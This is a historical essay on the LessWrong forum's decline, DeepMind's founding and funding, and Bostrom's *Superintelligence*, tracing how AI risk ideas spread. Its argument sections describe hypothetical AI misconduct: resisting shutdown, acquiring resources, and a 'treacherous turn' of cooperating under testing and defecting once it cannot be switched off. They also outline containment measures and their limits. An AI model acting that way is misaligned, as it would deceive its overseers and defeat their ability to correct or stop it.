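# How AI risk became a mainstream concern while LessWrong declined, 2013 to 2017

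## LessWrong's rise and decline, 2009 to 2017

LessWrong is a group blog and forum on human rationality, or how to think more accurately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, founded it in February 2009. Many of its members also shared his worry about AI risk, the danger that AI more capable than people could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. When the site opened, few people outside a small circle thought much about this danger. By the end of 2015, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a widely read book about it, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned his Twitter followers about it. AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for work on keeping AI beneficial, and a group of technologists had founded OpenAI, a laboratory that they hoped would make advanced AI turn out well.

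LessWrong declined over the same years. Its best-known writers left, most of its commenters stopped commenting, and in December 2015 the people who remained were discussing whether to close the forum to new posts and keep it as an archive. The readers and writers who had gathered around the site, who came to be called the rationalist community, now wrote on many separate blogs and social media accounts. Members called this scattering "the diaspora". Whether it reduced the community's influence, just as the outside world took up one of its main concerns, depends partly on what the forum had been doing for that concern. It also depends on when the forum declined, which is harder to date than most accounts suggest.

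### From Overcoming Bias to a forum

In November 2006 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started a group blog called Overcoming Bias, about how human judgment goes wrong. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg among the contributors named in one of the earliest surviving copies of the blog. Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers. Yudkowsky posted almost daily, on probability, cognitive biases, language, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI, and arranged the posts into series known as the Sequences.

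As the range of topics widened, Yudkowsky moved to a new site, according to the LessWrong team's *A Brief History of LessWrong*. LessWrong started with the old posts, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The new site ran on software in the style of the discussion site Reddit. Readers could register, reply to one another in threads and vote posts and comments up or down. The votes added up to a score called karma. From March 2009, readers could also publish their own posts.

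Before LessWrong, Yudkowsky had already started a forum about AI. From 2000 he ran a mailing list called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", where people discussed superintelligent machines and other technologies that most of the public would have found too strange to think about. *My recollection of how this all got started* is an early member's memoir of the list. A major topic was whether a generally intelligent machine would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the memoirist and many others eventually agreed. But the people who agreed were still no help, because they kept making elementary mistakes in reasoning. The memoirist remembers Yudkowsky growing so frustrated in one exchange about probability that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

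The history page on LessWrong's own wiki gives much the same account. Yudkowsky withdrew from the list to work on AI safety himself, made less progress than he had hoped, and then turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. He wanted a culture that would keep producing new researchers after he had gone back to research. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he writes more bluntly that after "years of bogging down" at his institute he threw up his hands and took on the job of creating rationalists. The essay also gives a second motive, which was to create a friendly public. Yudkowsky thought that some causes, of which his institute was an extreme case, need an audience that reasons a little better than usual before anyone will support them or even stand by sympathetically.

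Another reason was specific to AI risk. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if the first machine much more capable than people could also be the last one people get to build, nobody can run a series of trials to see which designs work. People would have to get the answer right by argument beforehand, and Yudkowsky had concluded that most people, including clever ones who agreed with him, were not good enough at arguing.

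LessWrong at first banned discussion of Yudkowsky's institute and of "Friendly AI", his name for a machine with safe goals. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* includes the ban in its list of items still to be added. But the forum and the institute remained closely linked. In 2011 Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two marketable books on rationality. He was also going to a conference on general AI to make connections for a future team that would build a friendly one. A document from that year on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later became a leading funder of AI risk work, describes both activities.

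### The argument about AI risk

The core argument starts from the premises that people control the planet's future because they outthink other animals, and that nothing known about intelligence limits it to the human level. A machine could therefore come to exceed people at planning, persuasion, science and engineering. If it could also engineer better machines, its abilities might grow very quickly. Its goals wouldn't necessarily be good, because a system can pursue almost any goal competently, and nobody knows how to specify what people value so that a machine following the specification literally would do what they want. Whatever its goal, a capable system will usually get further by gaining resources and keeping anyone from switching it off. A machine with slightly wrong goals would thus have reason to resist correction, and might be able to succeed. People who accept this argument conclude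 that someone has to work out how to give such a machine safe goals before anyone builds one.

Members of the community argued most publicly about the step about speed. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky held that a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very fast, an event the two nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected more gradual change. The answer matters because if growth is gradual, many people will see problems coming and get several chances to fix them, which weakens the case for solving everything in advance.

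That debate ended about two months before LessWrong opened. Yudkowsky had published a long treatment of the problem in 2001, and in 2006 he wrote the chapter on AI for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. The idea of a runaway sequence of machines designing better machines goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion". The argument therefore predated LessWrong, and a person could hold it in 2014 without ever having read the site. The forum added a large readership, a shared vocabulary and a place to raise objections.

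Three organizations and one movement overlapped with LessWrong. Yudkowsky's research organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and in its early years it did little more than support his own work. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024, studied threats to humanity's survival. In early 2012, FHI and MIRI were the only two sizeable research institutes with that focus. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) filed its papers as a nonprofit in 2011 and taught reasoning skills at in-person workshops. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, and a sizeable part of it came to count AI risk among the most pressing problems. The site's introduction to *Rationality: A-Z*, the collected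 edition of Yudkowsky's Sequences, credits the essays with ideas that helped shape MIRI, CFAR and much of effective altruism.

The forum's own contribution to work on AI risk in its busy years is less clear. Its main contribution was probably in decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose. In 2009 Yudkowsky began posting decision theory problems relevant to designing a friendly AI. Readers discussed them, which led to a workshop and then a separate mailing list. A participant later objected that LessWrong had contributed little to the theory Yudkowsky published, though it did produce a family of rival theories. The specialists had already started to move off the forum while it was still growing.

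Money and recruits also came by several routes. In February 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction that taught his ideas through its plot. According to a MIRI report that Rice quotes, MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the institute. Four people, all among MIRI's larger donors, named the story.

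### When the decline began

In June 2014 a member of the site plotted the posts with positive scores in its Discussion section, which held shorter and less polished pieces than the Main section. The monthly number of these posts had fallen since 2011, though the final year showed no clear trend. The total karma that readers gave each month had also fallen, while the average score per post stayed about level. The member took the level average as a sign that the remaining posts were no better than before. That conclusion seems too quick, because a post's score also depends on how many people vote, and a level average from fewer voters is compatible with slightly better posts.

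Pageviews and sessions (single visits, which can include several pages) began to decline a little later, in early 2012. Google Analytics recorded 52.2 million pageviews and 19.7 million sessions between 26 February 2009 and 3 January 2017, or roughly 18,000 pageviews a day. Both measures rose at the end of this period, after an effort to revive the site began in late November 2016, but the increase was small compared with the earlier decline.

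*Data Analysis of LW* presents some of the results of an analysis the LessWrong team ran in 2019, after the site's relaunch. It counts the people who posted, commented, voted or read each month, using only logged-in accounts and excluding posts with two upvotes or fewer. Most of these measures peaked around 2011, then held steady or declined slowly until 2015. It calls the period that followed "The Great Decline of 2015-2017". Just before the relaunch, there were no new commenters. Posting, voting and reading increased after the relaunch, but commenting had not recovered by 2019.

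| Measure | What it counts | When it turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Discussion posts with positive karma | 2011 |
| Pageviews and sessions | Every visit, with or without an account | Early 2012 |
| Monthly active users | Logged-in people who post, comment, vote or read | Slowly after about 2011, steeply from 2015 |
| Survey responses | People who answer the community's survey | After May 2016 |

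*A Brief History of LessWrong* puts the site's decline in 2015 and 2016. LessWrong's wiki has a peak in 2011 to 2013 and a trough in 2016 and 2017. The entry on LessWrong at the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the start of the decline to around 2013 and has activity down to a fraction of its best by 2015. These dates conflict less than they appear to. A forum can lose posts for years before its regulars leave, since people keep checking the site and arguing under whatever appears there. Visits without an account follow a different course, because search engines and old links keep bringing strangers to the archive. Most written histories use only one of these measures and don't mention the choice.

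The survey row in the table runs against all the others. Members had surveyed themselves since 2009, when 166 people answered. The count passed a thousand in 2011, reached 1,636 in the results of January 2014 and 1,503 a year later, and then doubled to 3,083 in May 2016, in the middle of the Great Decline. The next survey drew about 300. The organizers had opened the 2016 survey to the whole diaspora, a wider population than earlier surveys had covered, so the increase doesn't prove that the community grew, but the turnout makes it hard to believe that the community had dissolved.

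*2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Two* reports that 84.6% of respondents had not commented on LessWrong that year, and 1.2% had commented more than once a week. Over half had only ever read the site without registering, a share 19 points higher than in the 2014 survey. These figures partly reflect who answered. One respondent in ten had never heard of the Sequences, which suggests that many had arrived through other people's blogs and never belonged to the forum, so the 84.6% overstates how many people had stopped commenting. A cruder measure from late 2015 avoids that problem and also indicates low activity. One member checked the site's list of top contributors and found only seven people who had earned more than 100 points of karma in the previous 30 days.

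LessWrong's traffic held up better than members' talk of a dead site suggested. At the start of 2017, it still drew five to ten times as many pageviews and sessions as the EA Forum, and its pageviews seem never to have dropped below their 2010 level, though commenting did. But the EA Forum was young and small. Slate Star Codex, the blog that had taken over much of LessWrong's audience, would be a more telling comparison, and one member's impression was that it now dwarfed LessWrong. Pageviews also don't distinguish people reading old essays from people discussing new ones. Overall, the evidence is consistent with people still reading LessWrong but having mostly stopped writing for it.

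### Where the writers went, and why

Slate Star Codex took the largest share. Its author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, had been one of LessWrong's most popular writers under the name Yvain, and he published the blog's first post on 13 February 2013. *Rat Traps*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk on the movement's history, also names Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser among the top writers who started blogs. Muehlhauser had become MIRI's executive director in 2011. Yudkowsky went to Facebook, and others went to Tumblr, Twitter or private mailing lists. The 2016 survey asked people where they were active and let them name several places. Of the 1,950 who answered, 832 named Slate Star Codex, 353 LessWrong and 350 the rationalist community on Tumblr. In June 2015, a longtime reader commented under the post *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex* that they had no time to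 find out where everybody was now writing and felt left behind.

The explanation that members give most often is that the forum's leading people got busy with projects it had helped to start. By 2013, according to LessWrong's wiki, MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to give up community-building and do research. (The EA Forum has him turning to fan fiction at about that time, but by then he had been publishing his Harry Potter story for three years.) Anna Salamon, another regular, was running CFAR. MetaMed, a medical research company that MIRI's former president Michael Vassar and others launched in February 2013, took several more. Vaniver, a member who tried to rescue the site, compared it in *LessWrong 2.0* (2015) to a booster rocket that lifts its payload and then drops away. MIRI had got its money and its publicity, and no longer needed a forum to raise them. (The essay predates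 the rebuilt site of the same name.)

Many of these people had also moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they shared houses, went to the same parties and met at CFAR workshops. One writer, replying to Vaniver, described keeping a list of half-finished ideas for posts but never writing them up, because it was so much easier to talk about them with roommates. Readers who lived elsewhere missed these conversations, and newcomers had no record of them to find years later.

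A personal blog also freed writers from questions about what belonged on LessWrong. The site discouraged political argument, and another member recalled that Alexander gave this as one of his reasons for starting a blog. Whether effective altruism was a proper topic was never settled. Vaniver also suspected that much of Alexander's mainstream attention came because journalists and other outsiders found it much safer to link to a personal blog than to LessWrong, which had a reputation for oddity. If so, Alexander reached a larger audience by leaving the forum than he would have by staying.

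The forum could also be unpleasant. Another commenter under the same June 2015 post thought its culture had gradually led people to post less, and in less visible places. The commenter said that a piece good enough for Main in 2009 would now go into an open thread, the catch-all page for small remarks. Respondents to the 2016 survey described in their own words what had been wrong with LessWrong at its best. On the philosophical side, they most often mentioned narrow scholarship, followed by arrogance. On the community side, the top complaints were an unwelcoming manner and too much theory, with 12 mentions each. One user systematically downvoted everything that certain others wrote, until a moderator banned him on 3 July 2014. He apparently came back under another name by December. Throughout this period, the people in charge of the site kept the software running but did not develop it further.

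Nearly all of this evidence is recollection, much of it from people who had already left or who were trying to bring the others back, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Posts had been falling since 2011 and pageviews since early 2012, so the well-known departures of 2013 can't have started the decline. It more likely began with the end of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's run of near-daily essays, in 2009. Readers drawn by the essays and the Harry Potter story sustained the site for a couple of years, but no one replaced him at anything like his rate. Vaniver made the related point that by about 2012 the members had said most of what they had to say about rationality and did not know what to say next. As the number of posts fell, people visited less, which reduced the incentive to post.

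Writing more about AI risk was not an obvious way to revive LessWrong. In the 2016 survey, 1,459 people answered a question about how much attention a successor to the site should give to AI. Of these, 31% wanted less, 13% wanted more, and the rest were content with the existing amount.

### The public events against the curves

The four events that did most to bring AI risk before a wide public fall within eighteen months, from July 2014 to December 2015.

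| Date | LessWrong and its community | AI risk in public |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias | |
| November–December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate how fast AI could improve itself | |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky opens LessWrong | |
| 2011 | Most activity measures peak; posts begin to fall | |
| Early 2012 | Pageviews begin to fall | |
| February 2013 | Alexander starts Slate Star Codex; MetaMed launches | |
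| July 2014 | Slow slide; a moderator bans the mass-downvoter | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| August 2014 | Slow slide | Musk tweets that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons |
| January 2015 | The steep drop begins at about this time | The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, releases its open letter on AI |
| March 2015 | Yudkowsky finishes the Harry Potter story | |
| December 2015 | Vaniver asks whether to archive the site | Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI |
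| November 2016 | Members begin an effort to revive the site | |
| September 2017 | The rebuilt site opens as a public beta | |

Measured by posts or pageviews, LessWrong's decline began well before all four events. The number of active users, however, fell slowly at first and then steeply. Bostrom's book and Musk's tweet came during the slow decline, when the forum was still active. According to *Data Analysis of LW*, the median logged-in user still visited on four or five days a month through 2014. The open letter and OpenAI came near the start of the steep drop. By these counts, LessWrong still had a fair number of active users in the summer when AI risk became news, and lost most of them during the two or three years in which people with money and laboratories were deciding what to do about it.

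The order of events can't establish what caused what, because LessWrong's influence could have taken years to show. By March 2012 Bostrom had been working on his book for more than a year, so he began it close to LessWrong's peak and could have drawn on the forum then, whatever state the site was in when the book came out in July 2014. Similarly, a reader could have encountered the argument on LessWrong in 2010 and acted on it in 2015.

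The mainstreaming of AI risk might also have contributed to LessWrong's decline, by giving the forum's writers better things to do. If so, it would be a mistake to ask how much more influence the community might have had with its forum intact. This doesn't explain the first departures, which came more than a year before the book. It is more plausible for 2015, when new money and jobs were beginning to appear, but even then the regulars may simply have lost patience with a site that had few posts and neglected software.

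What remains is to go through the events singly and look for actual links. Four questions are worth putting to each of them.

1. Who carried the ideas? A philosopher at Oxford, a MIRI employee, a rich donor and an anonymous commenter all had different access to the people who mattered, and only some of them owed anything to LessWrong.
2. By what channel did the ideas travel? Candidates include a book, a private dinner, a conference, a grant, a blog and the forum itself. For a channel that already existed before 2009, the forum is not needed as an explanation.
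3. What part did LessWrong traceably play? An acknowledgment, a citation, a participant's own testimony or a documented first meeting through the site would count. A resemblance between an idea on the forum and an idea in a speech would not, because the argument was in circulation before the forum was.
4. What could a busier forum have changed? For this there has to be some decision still open at the time, and someone involved in it who read LessWrong or listened to people who did.

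## How AI risk reached DeepMind's founders and backers, 2009 to 2014

DeepMind is a London AI laboratory that Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 and sold to Google in January 2014. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do roughly any mental work people can do. Two of their early investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, were also the main donors to early work on AI risk, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. LessWrong was at its busiest during this period, so any evidence that the forum directly helped bring AI risk to people with money and laboratories should be easiest to find here.

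### What Tallinn read and whom he told

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and one of the founding engineers of Skype. In a 2018 interview at the Effective Altruism Global conference, he said the idea that had persuaded him most was that of an AI that keeps improving itself, which he had read about in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He looked for a flaw in the argument, as he would look for a bug in a program, and didn't find one. It didn't bother him that the people making the argument had few credentials.

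Tallinn was almost certainly worried about AI before he invested in DeepMind, although Fortune (2020) reported that the investment first made him worry. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), a transcript he edited with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Tallinn said that the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had been the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He already put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. His fund joined DeepMind's investors only after the first round.

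The transcript also includes objections from Karnofsky, a well-informed skeptic. He thought people could build an AI that worked like Google Maps, which shows a route but doesn't drive the car. Such a system would predict the results of different actions and leave the choice to its user. Tallinn replied that this would be unstable, because anyone could attach a simple program that repeatedly requested the best next step and carried it out. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous. But he was more worried that a person would use it to take control of the world, which he thought research on giving machines safe goals would do little to prevent. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic a decade later, was also on the call. He found the institute's notions of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they might not apply to whatever people actually built.

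In one of the emails that followed, Tallinn sent Karnofsky a LessWrong link to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky's essay on how a literal-minded wish-granter goes wrong. Karnofsky replied that he knew it. This link is the most direct evidence of LessWrong's part in the story, but the site served as an archive here, since Yudkowsky had written the essay for Overcoming Bias in 2007. Tallinn and Karnofsky held their discussion by phone and email.

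Tallinn's larger contribution was his reputation. He told Effective Altruism Global that some arguments needed a known name attached before people would take them seriously, and that he had offered his. His example was Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had heard the arguments about threats to humanity many times. Price wrote in *The New York Times* that he began taking them seriously only when he met someone with a practical reputation in software who already took them seriously. Price and Tallinn later founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees.

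Tallinn's reputation did little to help him recruit other rich people to the cause. At one of his first meetings about it, Thiel told him that trying to recruit them wouldn't work. In *Jaan Tallinn*, a 2020 interview on the Manifold podcast, Tallinn conceded that Thiel had been right. He had talked to "about a thousand billionaires or so" (surely a loose figure) with very little success. Elon Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money funds Open Philanthropy, had both become interested without him.

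### From Legg's lecture to Thiel's house

The fullest history of DeepMind is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), written with extensive access to Hassabis. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, Mallaby traces the company to a lecture that Legg gave in 2009. Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 and warned that it might threaten humanity and escape control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg giggled as he repeated the question, and had no answer. According to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of another interview with Mallaby, Hassabis met Legg at a lecture on AI safety, possibly the same one.

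Legg was therefore already worried about AI risk when he co-founded DeepMind. He also knew the people who shared that worry. Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's history describes Legg as Hassabis's link to a scene that included Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Legg's doctorate.

Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and a doctorate in neuroscience, and by Mallaby's account he had wanted to build a powerful AI since he was 17. A LessWrong member's *Book review* quotes Mallaby's judgment that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared one of its assumptions, that the safest course was for a single project to reach superintelligence first. He imagined a secluded center where elite scientists would work on it together. Mallaby traces this idea to the Manhattan Project and to *Ender's Game*, a novel about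 a child prodigy who saves the world from a space station.

In 2010 the founders went to the United States to look for money. According to Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The Summit was a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. When Karnofsky asked Tallinn what the Singularity Institute had produced, Tallinn cited the Summit as a valuable place to discuss and spread these ideas. Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, later credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded.

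Hassabis's account, which Business Insider retells from *The New York Times*, seems at first to leave Yudkowsky out. In it, Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house knowing that Thiel loved chess. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, though the two pieces count as equal in value. Thiel was impressed and agreed to meet all three founders the next day. Hassabis said he had been preparing for that meeting for a year. The two accounts are broadly compatible. If Hassabis had spent a year preparing, he had picked Thiel out long before anyone introduced them, and he needed Yudkowsky to make the introduction.

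Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested about $2 million for half of DeepMind, according to Mallaby, though *The New York Times* put the sum at about $2.25 million. Luke Nosek, another partner at the firm, was the main enthusiast, and he promised to fly to London for board meetings when his colleagues balked at a company so far from California. Thiel had reasons to invest that were unrelated to AI safety. He liked backing unpopular ideas, and he told Mallaby that Hassabis was the sort of founder who has one company in him.

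Tallinn's stake in DeepMind was much smaller than later accounts tend to imply. In a comment thread headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said that his fund had invested only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was also a director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. He told Manifold that he found the role a struggle because the inventions fascinated him, but each one made him take years off his estimate of how long people had left to prepare.

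### Whether the founders needed the community

Legg and Hassabis had their own routes to AGI and might have found other money, and Yudkowsky's influence isn't needed to explain why Hassabis wanted to build it. Legg's worry about AGI is harder to separate from the community, because he moved in the same small circle as Yudkowsky. Few AI researchers outside that circle would have passed the worry on to him. In *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), Tallinn recalled that when he began, more than ten years earlier, AI researchers had been "very dismissive" of the idea that AI could be dangerous.

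But both the circle and the argument were older than LessWrong. Besides the early texts by Good and Yudkowsky, *Timeline of AI safety* lists a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that makes points similar to Yudkowsky's. A 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal with disastrous results. A 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro described an AI's reasons for gathering resources and protecting itself. Legg could have read all of these before the forum opened, and Tallinn did his decisive reading on Overcoming Bias, a group blog. Yudkowsky may have gained Tallinn as a reader because he wrote on a shared site, but it wasn't one where anyone could post and vote.

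The claim about money is weaker. In 2010 most investors thought an AGI company was absurd, since AI programs couldn't reliably recognize a photograph of a cat. Before Thiel, the closest Hassabis had come to finding a serious investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that AGI was a way of "finding God's algorithm". Even Founders Fund had doubts. Its partners wanted to know what the product would be, and by late 2012 Thiel had decided that further investment was too expensive and, surprisingly for that year, too mainstream. The firm put some money into the third round but backed out of leading it at the last minute.

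DeepMind would have found investors more easily a few years later. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto trained AlexNet, an image recognition program whose success set off a race to hire AI researchers. If Hassabis had kept looking until then, someone would probably have backed him. My best guess is that Yudkowsky's introduction gave DeepMind a head start of a year or two. This was useful because by December 2013, just as the large technology companies were looking for laboratories to buy, DeepMind could show an AI playing Atari games.

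The introduction also did little to spread concern about AI risk, because Thiel was already funding work on it and Legg was already worried. Yudkowsky was in effect helping to finance a company that would try to build the kind of machine he was warning about.

LessWrong seems to have contributed little to any of this. Its readers may well have attended the Summit or made donations that helped keep the institute going, but no account of the founding depends on either. Even if nobody had used the forum in 2010, Legg would still have known Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky could still have approached Thiel.

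### The sale to Google and the ethics board

By 2013 Hassabis was spending half his time raising money in California, and he hated it. Musk owned a small stake in DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who became interested in the company. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind. Facebook offered more than Google did, but Hassabis turned Facebook down after deciding that Mark Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

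Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, its largest European acquisition up to then, according to Edge. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* reports that Hassabis made $136 million and kept the laboratory in London. According to Mallaby, Google spent close to $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the following decade, far more than any of the original backers could have supplied.

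The founders also asked for limits on what Google could do with their work. According to TBPN Digest, the terms ruled out weapons applications and provided for an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI. According to the LessWrong reviewer, Suleyman pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board. He worried about a wide range of harms from AI, including lost jobs, and didn't share Legg's belief in superintelligence. The board therefore wasn't simply a victory for the AI risk argument, even if Legg and Hassabis had their own reasons to want it.

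The board failed within a couple of years. Hassabis had invited Musk to join, partly to avoid hard feelings about the sale, and the board held a tense meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also present. In 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, with Hoffman's support. Hassabis felt the two men had listened to his plans under the pretence of good faith and then used them against him.

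Google had little reason to keep the arrangement. After the sale, the founders could withhold only their own work, and outsiders could not enforce the terms. Millicosm reports that the oversight committee no longer exists, that Google has completely absorbed DeepMind, and that the company sells military technology to the government. Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has not fully kept the commitment about weapons. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward.

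## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* on 3 July 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)*. The dense Oxford University Press book, with more than forty pages of endnotes, brought the argument about AI risk to many people who would never have read it on a forum. Much of the argument was already circulating, and some of the people who had developed it wrote on LessWrong. The book could therefore have spread the forum's ideas to a wide public without the forum's name on them.

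### How the book came about

Bostrom grew up in Sweden and studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to extend human lives and abilities far beyond their present limits. Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg also belonged to it. As Tom Ough recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom, so the two didn't need LessWrong to exchange ideas.

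In 2005 James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest donation up to then. A small part of it started Bostrom's institute, FHI, and was enough to pay a few people for three years. Bostrom hired people with wide interests and tried to shield them from ordinary academic duties. They didn't have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. Sandberg was one of the first. Toby Ord, who later helped found effective altruism, and Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, also joined early.

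At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. They turned toward AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning improved. Bostrom was then writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, and Ough reports that the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the whole project.

### The argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom starts from the familiar premise that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. He compares humanity's future under smarter machines to gorillas' position under people today. Bostrom thought such machines were somewhat likely to arrive this century, but his argument doesn't depend on their arriving soon.

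Bostrom considers five paths to superintelligence: programming an AI, scanning a human brain and running it as software, improving brains biologically, connecting brains to computers, and linking people in better networks and organizations. Digital minds have the most room to grow. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 5* (2014), their components could be ten million times faster than neurons and could communicate about two million times faster. Owners could also copy and edit these minds.

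The speed of the change is the next step. Bostrom writes it as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Human engineers supply the effort at first. Bostrom calls the point where the system starts to supply most of it the crossover. Suppose that the system's contribution is proportional to its intelligence, I, and that recalcitrance stays at a constant k. Then dI/dt = cI/k, where c is another constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that it equals kI, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends heavily on recalcitrance, which nobody has measured.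 Bostrom judged that a takeoff would probably be explosive.

In a takeoff of hours or days, the leading project could get far ahead before any rival or government reacted. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A machine with that advantage could establish a singleton, a single agency that makes the world's highest-level decisions.

A superintelligence's actions would depend on its goals. Bostrom gives names to two steps of the older argument. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different final goals would still share some intermediate ones. He lists five, and people would be in the way of several of them: preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own minds, perfecting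 their technology and acquiring resources.

Bostrom argues that a machine's good behavior in testing, while it is still weak, is little evidence that it will be safe later. A machine with bad goals that understood its position would cooperate for as long as people could switch it off, and would stop cooperating once they couldn't. He calls this change the "treacherous turn".

The control problem is how to control what a superintelligence would do. Bostrom sorts the methods into two groups. The first limits what the machine can do. Its builders can confine it, give it incentives, limit its abilities, or set tripwires that shut it down if it does something suspicious. He expects these measures to help only for a time. The second group shapes the machine's goals. Literal instructions fail badly here, since a machine with the goal of making people smile could paralyze their facial muscles into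 smiles. Programmers might instead give it modest ambitions, start from a mind whose motives are already decent, or have it work out good values by an indirect procedure.

Near the end of the book, Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He also favors collaboration, because teams in a race have reason to skimp on safety. In his model of such a race, giving the teams more information could increase the danger.

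### Whose ideas they were

Bostrom took the idea of a possible intelligence explosion from I. J. Good, whose 1965 passage he quotes at length. He took growth figures from Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Bostrom reports that another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, but says he places little weight on this.

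| Idea in the book | Earlier version | What Bostrom added |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965; Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on Overcoming Bias, 2008 | The fraction above, and an analysis of each term |
| Goals independent of intelligence | Yudkowsky, on mailing lists and blogs | A name and a general statement, in a journal article of 2012 |
| Shared intermediate goals | Steve Omohundro, 2008 | The list of five, and the link to the orthogonality thesis |
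| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky, 2004 | A comparison with rival proposals |
| Paperclip maximizer | Bostrom's own paper of 2003 | A place in a wider catalogue of failures |
| Singleton | Bostrom's own paper of 2006 | An account of how a machine might become one |

Coherent extrapolated volition is the idea in the book that most clearly comes from Yudkowsky. It is the proposal that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky published it five years before LessWrong opened.

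Other influences are harder to trace. The book's first page of history attributes humanity's leap in ability to relatively minor changes in the brain. *AI Takeoff*, an entry from LessWrong's wiki, credits Yudkowsky with a similar point about the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees. Either man could have got the idea from the other or from a biology textbook. Bostrom writes that ideas spread beyond the project and others came in while he was working on it, and that the influences were too many to document fully.

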